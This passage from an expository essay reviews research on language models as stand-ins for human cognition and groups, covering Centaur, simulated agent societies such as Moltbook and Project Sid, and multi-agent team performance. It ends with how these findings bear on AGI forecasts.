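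Binz and colleagues offered some evidence that Centaur's internal workings resemble those of people. After fine-tuning, its internal activity better predicted brain scans of people doing a decision task. For people reading sentences, however, the average correlation improved by only 0.007, according to the 2024 version of the paper. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether human-like behaviour is evidence of a shared mechanism, since regularities in the training data may account for some of the model's success. Brain scans are more direct evidence of mechanism than behaviour is, but two systems can carry similar information and process it differently.

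Binz and colleagues wrote that the next step was to turn Centaur into a finished theory, and they tried this on a single experiment. Participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break ties.

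This rule fitted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule didn't. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the backing of a more reliable expert. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average, in which a positive rating from expert i is worth:

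wᵢ = σtᵢ + (1 − σ)

Here t is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for the four experts, from most to least reliable, and σ measures how much a person cares about reliability. Product A scores 1 for any σ if only the most reliable expert likes it. Product B scores 2 − 1.25σ if only the second and third experts like it. The strict rule always favours B, but the weighted average favours A for anyone whose σ is above 0.8.

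The new rule fitted the data as well as Centaur. On a measure that penalises complexity, where lower is better, it scored 71.7, against 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the strict rule. It is also short enough for a person to understand and test. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes later work in which Binz and his coauthors used Centaur to refine other interpretable models in the same way. This partly answers the complaint that prediction contributes nothing to theory, because the researchers used Centaur to find choices their theory did not explain.

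*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses Centaur in place of human participants. AI agents develop theories from fifty simulated experiments with 25 synthetic participants each, and the researchers then test the theories in ten experiments with real people. They report that such theories can generalise to humans. The human experiments are essential because a theory that fits Centaur's choices might describe quirks of the model that people don't share.

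## How well simulated groups match real ones

Unlike survey respondents, the members of a group respond to one another, so one simulated person's mistake can spread to the rest. To study groups, researchers let simulated people, called agents, interact. A designer writes a persona for each agent, such as a chef with bread to give away. On each agent's turn, a program assembles a prompt from the persona, some of the agent's memories and any new messages. The language model replies with a message, an action or both. Before the next round, the program determines the result, for example by moving the bread from the chef to a villager, and adds the event to the memories of the agents present.

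The model's parameters usually stay fixed during a simulation, so an agent can learn only through its memory. If the program doesn't record an argument that changed an agent's mind, the agent will return to its old opinion in the next conversation. How much agents influence one another therefore depends on both the model and what the designers let them remember.

### From 25 agents to 2.6 million

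In 2023, Joon Sung Park, who later led the interview study of 1,052 Americans, and his team put 25 agents in a virtual town. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes later populations of about 1,000 agents in Project Sid, 65,000 on an AI-only social network called Chirper.ai, and 2.6 million on Moltbook. The Moltbook figure counts registrations, and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) found only 183,565 accounts that had posted or commented by the end of July, about 7% as many.

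*Project Sid* (2024) placed its agents in the video game Minecraft. Each agent ran ten modules at once, including ones for memory, goals, speech and action, which could contradict each other. If one agent asked another for a pickaxe, the second agent's speech module might agree while its action module sent it exploring. The first agent would then try to mine with a tool it didn't have. The designers added a central controller that makes one decision and passes it to the other modules, so that agents more often do what they say.

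The researchers report that their agents took on specialised roles, followed and changed collective rules, and spread a religion. Their measurements are better evidence that the agents were competent than that they behaved realistically. The best agents gathered 30 to 40 kinds of item in half an hour, roughly as many as a person with some experience of the game can, but these agents started too far apart to meet. In a society of 50, the researchers checked whether the agents' opinions of one another fitted the personalities in their personas, using a language model to score both. Neither test compared a society of agents with a group of human players.

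### How agents agree on a convention

The naming game allows a closer comparison because researchers have run versions of it with both people and agents. Players meet in pairs and try to choose the same name for something. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used groups of 24 agents, all copies of one language model, and a list of ten letters as the possible names. Partners each gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see the results of its last five games but wasn't told that it belonged to a group or that its partners changed.

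The groups still agreed on a single letter. Groups using three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds, while those using Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. This matches human experiments, in which people settle on shared names without anyone organising them.

The choice of letter was less humanlike, or at least nobody had reported the same effect in people. When agents had only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time. That is too close to half to count as a preference, so a test of single agents before the game would have missed the bias that emerged later. By the third game, agents picked M about 56% of the time, because they didn't treat the two letters alike when the evidence was mixed. Agents that had played M when their first partner played Q, then Q when their second partner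 played M, went back to M 85% of the time. Agents with the reverse experience went back to Q only 45% of the time. Each small advantage for M made later agents more likely to meet it, until the group settled on one letter.

The researchers then tried to overturn an established letter by adding agents who always played the other one. In human experiments, a committed minority of about 25% can change a group's convention. For the agents, the necessary share ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even without any committed agents. The settings differed somewhat between models, so the exact range isn't reliable, but results that vary this widely are a poor guide to how people change their customs. However, Flint Ashery and colleagues were studying AI populations in their own right and didn't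 offer them as stand-ins for people.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything emerged. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified both the type of game (coordination) and the best move after a success (repeating it). The agents might therefore be reproducing published research on how such games end. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the program itself discards an agent's other options after a match, which makes agreement more likely.

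In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that discarding options is a standard part of the naming game. They also asked each model how many opponents it had, and every model assumed there was only one. If each pair stuck to its first success, different pairs would stick to different letters and the group would never agree. Knowing how the game usually ends also wouldn't lead agents to give up an established letter when a minority pushes for another.

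That seems a good answer for bias and tipping points. The models may still have learned from text how to treat a partner, but people learn that from others too. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in such games. Their objection matters more when a simulation reproduces a famous human result, because that result may have been in the model's training data.

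### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, looks like the discussion site Reddit, but AI agents write the posts and comments. A human owner configures each agent, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the public record doesn't show how much of the activity the owners prompted. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites.

If agents influence one another as people do, they should write more of what others reward. Li, Li and Zhou tested this by splitting each agent's posts into batches, for example of ten, and comparing the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest. They used a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, so that d, the distance between two sets of posts, is small when the posts are about similar things. Their measure of learning is:

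NP = [d(next, unpopular) − d(current, unpopular)] − [d(next, popular) − d(current, popular)]

Here "current" is the whole batch and "next" is the batch that follows. NP is positive if the agent moves away from its unpopular posts and towards its popular ones. For example, if the distance to the unpopular posts rises from 0.30 to 0.33 and the distance to the popular ones falls from 0.30 to 0.25, NP is 0.03 + 0.05, or 0.08. The measured values centred on zero and looked much the same after the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post also didn't make an agent's later posts more like that post.

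This is good evidence that votes and conversations did little to change what agents wrote about. It is weaker evidence that agents differ from people, because the researchers compared the agents with chance rather than with human users, whose topics might not follow their votes closely either. The study also covers only the site's first few weeks.

*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found more influence between agents. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, objected when others broke a community's norms, and wrote more hostile replies in threads that began with hostile posts. These findings may be compatible with those of Li, Li and Zhou, since votes can make an agent post more often without changing what it writes about.

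Over a longer period, Moltbook's communities did come to differ from one another, as human ones do. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 communities over 100 days. The average distance between two communities' vocabularies, on a scale where 0 means identical, rose from 0.39 in week 5 to 0.52 in week 22. This result alone doesn't show that the agents were learning the local way of talking.

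But agents who stayed for a long time didn't adapt their language. Newcomers tended to join communities whose posts already resembled theirs, and agents who fitted in stayed active longer. Earlier research found that new members of human forums pick up the local vocabulary, although those who never do are also more likely to leave. Members of a Moltbook community therefore write alike, as they do in human forums, but without the adaptation that is part of how this happens among people. A simulation built on Moltbook might forecast the vocabulary of a stable forum quite well, but fail to predict what happens when people who can't leave have to get along.

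Anger also seemed to spread less among AI agents than among people. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) found that negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. About 30% of replies to negative messages were negative, compared with 20% of all comments, so some negativity carried over, but 53% of the replies were neutral. The researchers suggest that the training that makes chatbots polite may also dampen emotion. Their human comparison comes from earlier studies of other sites.

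Di Ciocco and colleagues compared Moltbook more directly with Reddit as it was in the first half of 2008, when Reddit users had just become able to create communities. Reddit's communities covered more varied material, differed more from one another and stayed closer to the subjects in their names, while Moltbook's drifted away from their names over time. Reddit users more often replied to each other in chains, whereas many Moltbook exchanges went one way. About 41% of active Reddit users wrote at least one comment, compared with 25% of active Moltbook agents.

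Even this comparison is imperfect, because Reddit's users in 2008 weren't a cross-section of humanity. The Moltbook data also varies by source. Di Ciocco and colleagues collected 17.7 million comments up to the end of July, while the public archive that Li, Han and colleagues used has only 1.7 million up to early May, although both contain similar numbers of posts. So the archive may be missing many replies, which are the best place to look for influence.

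Moltbook supports the sceptics' view that putting machines in contact doesn't socialise them, but it doesn't show that machines can't be influenced. The naming-game agents changed their choices after almost every failure, and *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which agents changed their beliefs once enough of their neighbours disagreed. The naming-game program put recent games into every prompt, whereas most Moltbook agents, according to Li, Han and colleagues, seem to have no lasting memory of their own experiences and respond to a fixed description and the current thread. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which an agent's configuration file mattered far more than feedback from others. Better memory might make agents easier to influence, though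 not necessarily in the way humans are.

### Why errors don't average out

A simulation with a million agents may seem more trustworthy than one with a hundred, since individual mistakes should cancel. They cancel only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The variance of the average error among n agents is:

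σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent errors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would be equally informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
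| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of a thousand agents is about as accurate as the average of three independent ones, and so is the average of a million. For example, if each agent typically misjudges support for a new tax by 10 percentage points, the average of 1,000 agents will typically be off by 5.5 points. If their errors were independent, it would typically be off by 0.3 points.

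The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. The real value depends on the models and the question, but there are good reasons to expect it to be well above zero. Most simulated societies run on copies of one model, so all their agents learned from the same text. Mixing models from different companies may lower the correlation less than hoped. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, point to evidence that separately built models represent concepts in increasingly similar ways as they get bigger.

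A good simulation should reproduce the mistakes that real people share, without adding mistakes that only the agents share. Those added errors may cancel out of an experiment's average effect, but they remain in a prediction of what a group will decide.

Interaction can make agents' errors worse. The naming-game agents turned a small shared quirk about the letter M into a consensus. In *Project Sid*, an agent that falsely claimed to have eaten could come to believe it no longer needed food, and agents could pass such false beliefs on to each other. Comparing a simulation with real groups can reveal errors that all the agents share, which adding more agents won't do.

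### Forecasting a culture without copying its members

Human groups also amplify weak preferences, which may make some groups easier to forecast. In one experiment that Guilbeault and colleagues describe, large groups that had no contact with each other invented categories for things they had never seen. The groups ended up with similar categories even though their members had thought differently at first. A model that has learned the preferences most people share might therefore predict where a culture is heading, even if it is bad at predicting individuals.

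Their best example is a 2024 study by Austin Kozlowski, Hyunku Kwon and Evans. The researchers used GPT-3, whose training text predated the COVID-19 pandemic, to simulate Republicans and Democrats. The model predicted each side's later attitudes and arguments about vaccine mandates. Its training text couldn't have included those arguments, so this is evidence that older text contains enough information about American politics to forecast some reactions to a new event.

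It is also a favourable case, because American party loyalties constrain opinions unusually strongly. Guilbeault and colleagues acknowledge this and expect less success with weaker identities, such as being a birdwatcher. They also knew how the pandemic had gone when they designed the study, although the model had no information about it. Publishing such forecasts before the event, including on issues where the parties haven't yet taken sides, would provide stronger evidence.

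Guilbeault and colleagues also discuss simultaneous discoveries. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone patents on the same day in 1876. If the ideas available at a given time make some discoveries easy to make, several people should make them at about the same time. In a 2026 study, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn looked for such discoveries among scientific papers. They used a neural network to place papers in a mathematical space according to which papers cite which, and found pairs of breakthroughs that had disrupted the same area of research.

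Guilbeault and colleagues treat this as a sign that discoveries are predictable. But the method identifies twins by the later work that builds on them, so it finds them only after both have appeared. The result supports the idea that discoveries depend on a shared culture, which the sceptics also believe, but it isn't a forecast. Other studies they cite come closer to forecasting by using the positions of scientists and ideas in such a space to predict which combinations will have an impact.

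They propose a stricter test based on the historian Paul Forman's argument that the culture of 1920s Germany made physicists more willing to accept quantum mechanics. Researchers would train one model on writing from that culture and another on writing from a different culture with the same technical knowledge. If Forman was right, quantum mechanics should be closer to the first model's ideas than to the second's. Finding a second culture that knew the same physics would be hard, and nobody has yet run the test.

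Guilbeault and colleagues also claim that measuring a culture better can make it harder to forecast. They playfully call this an uncertainty principle, after Heisenberg's rule that one can't know both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly. For example, a pollster identifies a new group of voters, and campaigns write messages aimed at them. If the messages change the voters' opinions, the pollster's accurate description soon becomes outdated. Language models could speed this up because the same model can describe a group's opinions and write the messages that change them.

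The mechanism is plausible, but Guilbeault and colleagues argue for the principle without demonstrating it. They write that forecasts of cultural change have already become less accurate, but they don't measure any decline. Part of the evidence they cite is that models degrade when trained on other models' output, which is a different problem. A direct test would score the same kind of forecast year after year and compare areas where people use AI heavily with areas where they don't. Forecasts could turn out to be less accurate where AI use is heavy, or more accurate, since Guilbeault and colleagues also report that AI is making people's writing and scientific research more alike, and a more uniform culture might be easier to forecast.

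## What AI agents achieve by working in groups

A team of AI agents can do the work of a human group without imitating the people in it. The team may not be necessary, because a single agent with the same resources might do the work equally well.

Designers mostly use three arrangements. In the first, independent attempts, every agent works alone on the same task, and a simple rule, usually a majority vote, picks one of the finished answers. No agent can correct another, so the method fails when most of them make the same mistake.

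When a group has a coordinator, that agent splits the task into parts, sends each part to a worker and combines the workers' reports. The workers don't communicate with one another. The coordinator can catch a worker's mistake, but it sees only what the worker reports. If the coordinator divides the task badly, the workers can't fix the plan.

In open exchange, often called debate, every agent reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually for two or three rounds. Agents can correct one another this way, but they can also talk one another out of a right answer. The amount of reading also grows faster than the group. If every agent reads all the others' messages, ten agents read 90 in a round and twenty read 380.

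### What a vote can and can't do

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

P = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four agents are right. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 70% to 84%, and with enough agents accuracy would approach 100%. But if each agent were right only 40% of the time, a majority of five would be right only 32% of the time.

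Now suppose the agents learned from the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. Each has an 85% chance of being right on 80% of questions, but only a 10% chance on the other 20%. Each agent is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote among five is right only 78% of the time. A vote among a million would be right 80% of the time, because the majority would be right on all the questions in the first group and none in the second. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which something its members have in common makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

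*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, so the panel failed the minimal test of collective intelligence, that a group should beat its best member. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because choosing it requires knowing in advance which model is best.

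Panels of models that judge other models' work have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges' votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. To account for questions that are hard for every judge, the researchers also compared the real votes with those of simulated judges that found the same questions hard but otherwise erred independently. Designers can at least allow for shared errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of such errors to the votes of 28 language models and used it to choose how many votes to require when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse.

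### Whether talking helps

A debating team does more computing than a single agent, so beating one agent's first attempt doesn't show that the debate helped. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine published studies with this in mind. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt scored 67.0% on average and five agents scored 71.5% after debating. But a vote on the same five agents' first answers, written before they read one another's, scored 74.7%, so debating lowered the team's score by about three points.

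Nine studies compared teams of AI agents with both a single attempt and a baseline that combined several independent attempts. Teams beat the single attempt in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they did no better than the baseline. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures can't show how often this happens across the whole literature.

Debate can hurt because it makes agents agree too quickly. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many independent agents a team of N is worth, judging by the variety of its answers:

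N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^−β)

This is the formula for correlated errors in simulated groups, except that the correlation, cN^−β, can fall as the team grows. If β is zero, the correlation stays at c, and a team of any size is worth at most 1/c agents. When copies of a small model debated arithmetic word problems, β was about zero and c was 0.57, so even a very large team would be worth only about 1.8 agents. Thirty agents that rechecked their own answers without seeing anyone else's were worth about six.

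Less variety isn't always harmful, because agents may agree on the right answer. Agents in the debates switched from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. But the team did no better than agents rechecking their own work, so most of the benefit seems to come from rechecking rather than from what the other agents said. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) adds that variety reliably helps only among correct lines of reasoning. Most of the models in these experiments were small, and stronger ones may make better use of each other's arguments.

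When every agent has read the same material, a message can only save its reader some thinking, because it can't provide new evidence. Talking should help more when each agent knows something different, as on the bridge of the *Palau*, where the sailors taking the bearings and the plotter each had part of what the team needed.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents a choice between four candidates. Each agent saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, but only two of the six that favoured the right one. After debating, the agents chose correctly 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single agent that saw all the criteria was right 92.5% of the time. At least one agent left out some of its private information in 94% of cases.

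The agents were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the score is weak evidence of how current models would perform. The failure is still instructive, because the navigation team's procedure requires sailors to call out every bearing instead of leaving disclosure to their judgement. A designer could likewise have a program pass on each agent's evidence automatically.

### Which tasks reward a team

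Some researchers hoped that adding agents would improve results as steadily as adding parameters improves a model. Qian and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*. They arranged agents in networks where each node was an agent that revised a piece of work and each link was a critic that told the next agent what to improve. Only the revised work passed along the network, so later agents did not have to read every conversation. The largest networks had 64 nodes, which requires 2,016 critics when every pair is linked.

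The quality Q of the work followed an S-shaped curve as the number of nodes n grew:

Q = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log n − α))) + δ

Performance rose slowly, then quickly, as agents were added, and in most networks levelled off at around a hundred agents, including critics. Majority voting levelled off at about eight agents and improved results by only 0.9%. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 made many mistakes for a critic to find. The finished work was also 7.5 times longer with 16 nodes than with one, which helped on measures that favour length. On a test of writing short programs, a single agent reasoning step by step scored 61%, better than small teams arranged in any of the six network shapes.

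Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on multi-step tasks, each working alone and in four kinds of team. Teams and single agents had the same maximum number of steps in total, so each team member had fewer. The table gives approximate success rates for three of the kinds of team.

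| Task | One agent | No contact | Coordinator | Open exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Financial analysis suits a team of agents because one can read the news while another reads a company's official filings and a third studies its operations. Making an object in Minecraft doesn't divide up this way. To build a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. In a team, the coordinator assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary.

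When the agents had no contact, a program joined their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote, so the poor results aren't evidence against voting.

Kim and colleagues also offer the rule of thumb that a team tends to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and to hurt when it succeeds more often. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help or hurt in 15 of 16 results on software and command-line tasks. But each result is based on only 20 tasks, and the statistical effect behind the rule disappeared under a stricter analysis that accounts for having only six sets of tasks. If the rule holds, better models will make teams unnecessary on today's tasks, but a single agent will still usually fail at some harder tasks.

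Coordination also gets expensive quickly. Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of n agents needs this many turns to finish a task:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, going from five agents to ten triples the number of turns. The experiments used up to nine agents with two of the models, and one of those models did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams of agents building applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight engineers. Low token use doesn't show that teams of this size write the best software.

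Every message between agents also leaves something out. A coordinator works from other agents' summaries, whereas a single agent can still see what it has read. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of tokens to think with. The single agents did as well as the teams or better, unless the researchers made it hard enough for the single agents to use what they had read.

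*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) is the most direct follow-up to the 45% rule. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 customer service conversations in which a language model played the customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The team of agents had a coordinator that talked to the customer, a worker that used the database, and an adviser on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. When Yang and Shi removed the limit on how much text the team could generate, it at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

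However, this team was seriously handicapped because its coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database tools. Of the coordinator's orders to change the database, the worker carried out only about a quarter exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't run the full experiment with it. They also found that the tie became a 10-point gain for the team when they used a different simulated customer. The study is good evidence that a planner has to know what its workers can do, but weak evidence about well-designed teams.

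### Teams with something to check against

Some of the evidence is positive. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) recommends mixture-of-agents, in which several agents answer in parallel and another merges their answers. Mixture-of-agents was among the best methods for the computing power it used, provided there were more parallel answers than rounds of merging.

Agents can also build on each other's work when a computer can verify it. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that generates verified programs by dividing the work into smaller goals and letting agents share their progress. With GPT-5, giving one team more computing power worked better than starting a second, separate team until the first had made about 1,200 calls to the model. For a single agent working through the problem in sequence, starting over became better much sooner, after about 22 calls.

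Agents that work alone for a long time also reach a point where starting over is more useful than continuing. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long runs with independent attempts, using the Elo scale from chess. If two groups are equally skilled but one makes ten times as many attempts, the best attempt is ten times as likely to come from that group, and odds of ten to one equal 400 Elo points. Some agents at first gained more than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens, but all of them eventually gained less than that. Past that point, several separate agents are more useful than one that keeps going, even if they don't communicate.

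### Accumulation across generations

Henrich's model of cultural accumulation depends on learners who copy the best performer and sometimes improve on what they copied. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, built artificial learners that do this. They were small neural networks, not language models, and they learned by trial and error to recall a sequence of digits, visit goals in the right order on a grid, or find a short route between cities.

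Each new learner shared its environment with the best member of the previous generation and could watch what it did. Nothing rewarded the learner for imitating. It earned points only for its own success, so it had to discover when copying was worthwhile. In one version, each learner had K trials, numbered from 0, and the chance of seeing the older agent at any moment fell steadily:

p = 1 − k/(K − 1)

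The learner could always see the older agent in the first trial but never in the last, when it had to do the task alone. The learner's behaviour then became the example for the next generation.

Cook and colleagues found that the generations did better on all three tasks than a single learner with as much experience as all of them combined. In a version where each generation trained a new network from scratch, agents on the digit task overtook the single learner after one handover, even though the single learner had trained for as long as five generations. It had settled too early on behaviour that worked at first, whereas a new generation could keep the useful behaviour without the old habits.

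While preparing learners for the digit task, the researchers let them watch an expert that made deliberate errors. Surprisingly, learners that had watched a nearly perfect expert accumulated less afterwards, apparently because they relied on copying and explored too little. Those that had watched a very unreliable expert never learned to copy well.

This is cumulative improvement through a process much like the human one, but on a tiny scale. The program measured success exactly and the researchers' code picked the best agent of each generation, whereas human learners have to work out for themselves whom to copy. On the route task, the version that trained new networks also improved little after the second generation.

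### Conversation inside one model

A single model may already do some of what a group does by talking. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), which James Evans co-wrote, proposes that reasoning models learn to imitate a dialogue between several perspectives. When researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, the models began to write more conversationally. Models first trained on conversational reasoning also improved faster than those first trained on monologues.

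This fits the claim by Evans and his coauthors in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence is social, but it doesn't help the sceptic much. If discussion is useful because someone raises an objection, one model can write both the claim and the objection. However, it can't supply a second person's separate experience, and a problem that misleads it in one voice may well mislead it in the others.

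### Large projects and open questions

Developers now run far bigger teams than these experiments used. In July 2026, a project to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, used about 50 agent workflows, and Anthropic has described running about 30,000 agents at once. In another July 2026 evaluation, agents coordinated without being told to. The number of agents shows that a company can keep that many agents working, but not how much they gained from being connected. Measuring that gain would require a comparison with agents working separately with the same computing power.

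In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) examined work that no test or formal proof can check. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and those researchers graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have been less receptive to a different approach because they already had their own answers. Even so, their judgement is probably better informed than that of an overworked conference reviewer. In this test, the agents fell short in the research rather than the programming.

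### What the agents still get from people

Agents can now divide up work that splits into parts, search in many directions at once and catch some of each other's mistakes. They are less good at combining information that is spread across the group, though the clearest evidence for this comes from a small model.

Nobody has shown that agents can maintain a durable institution. A human navigation team trains its own replacements, but in most of these experiments the team of agents exists for only one task. Cook's learners did replace one another, but they had no roles or rules to pass on.

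There is also little evidence that agents can select good ideas over a long period. A scientific community spends years deciding which results deserve more work, often before anyone can prove them right. The experiments here relied on selection from outside the group, by an answer key, a proof checker or a line of code that picked the best learner. Agents that had to choose for themselves might all make the same attractive mistake, as the 15 models did with Colombian law.

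Developers replace whole generations of models within a year or two, so the members of an institution of agents could all change at once, which rarely happens to a laboratory or a ship's crew. The new members could read everything their predecessors had written down, but this would help only if the records contained what they needed to know.

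## What the argument implies for AGI forecasts

Gaps like these delay AGI only if AGI needs what is missing. A forecaster who isn't sure can express the doubt as a number. Let p be the probability that a machine has to reproduce the process by which human groups think in order to become an AGI. Then:

P(AGI by a date) = p × P(by that date if required) + (1 − p) × P(by that date if not)

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives AGI by some date a 5% chance if the process is required and a 60% chance if it isn't. If p, the probability that the process is required, is 0.3, the forecast is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 60%, or about 44%. If p is 0.8, the forecast is 16%. Each increase of 0.1 in p lowers the forecast by 5.5 percentage points.

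The argument should therefore matter a little even to people who doubt it, but it supports "decades away or impossible" only for people nearly certain of it. Bringing this forecast below 10% requires p above 0.9, and it is hard to be that sure when humans are the only example of general intelligence anyone can study.

New evidence should also change p. Suppose a sceptic starts with p at 0.8, and thinks a machine has a 20% chance of passing a test of socialisation if the process is required and an 80% chance if it isn't. If a machine passes, Bayes' rule reduces p to (0.8 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), or 0.5, and the forecast rises from 16% to about 33%. If the sceptic instead drops a marker such as Collins's trophy sentence after machines have met it, and leaves p unchanged, they have to argue that the marker was never a good test.

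### One professional, an organisation or a research field

The value of p depends on what the machine has to match. In *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, the research project AI Impacts treats human groups as existing examples of superhuman intelligence and lists ways they outdo their members. The simplest is aggregation. For example, ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one.

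Members of a group can catch one another's mistakes too. In a 1932 experiment by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. Nobody solved the last two problems, but most of the suggestions that groups rejected while working on them were wrong. The person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. Adding people doesn't always help, though. In a 1952 experiment with the game twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs.

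Aggregation is easy for machines, because once a program can do a therapist's job, a company can run ten copies of it. Developers already have enough chips to run far more. If aggregation were the only advantage groups had over individuals, machines would match an organisation almost as soon as they matched a single professional.

The gap looks very different if one treats a group's work as a single long task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete, which it calls the model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. By May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. It gave no more precise figure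 because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 and assumes it keeps doubling every four months, roughly the rate Anthropic reports. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Work to match | Hours | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One professional for a month | 167 | 3.4 | mid-2027 |
| One professional for a year | 2,000 | 7.0 | late 2028 |
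| Organisation of 1,000 for a year | 2 million | 16.9 | early 2032 |
| Research field of 100,000 for a year | 200 million | 23.6 | early 2034 |

On the same trend, going from one professional to a research field adds over five years. The last two rows aren't serious forecasts, because a thousand people working for a year aren't doing one enormous task. If their work splits into separate parts, copies of a machine that can do a single part will be enough, and the extra years aren't needed. If the work depends on how they coordinate, we can learn little about it from how long one model can keep working.

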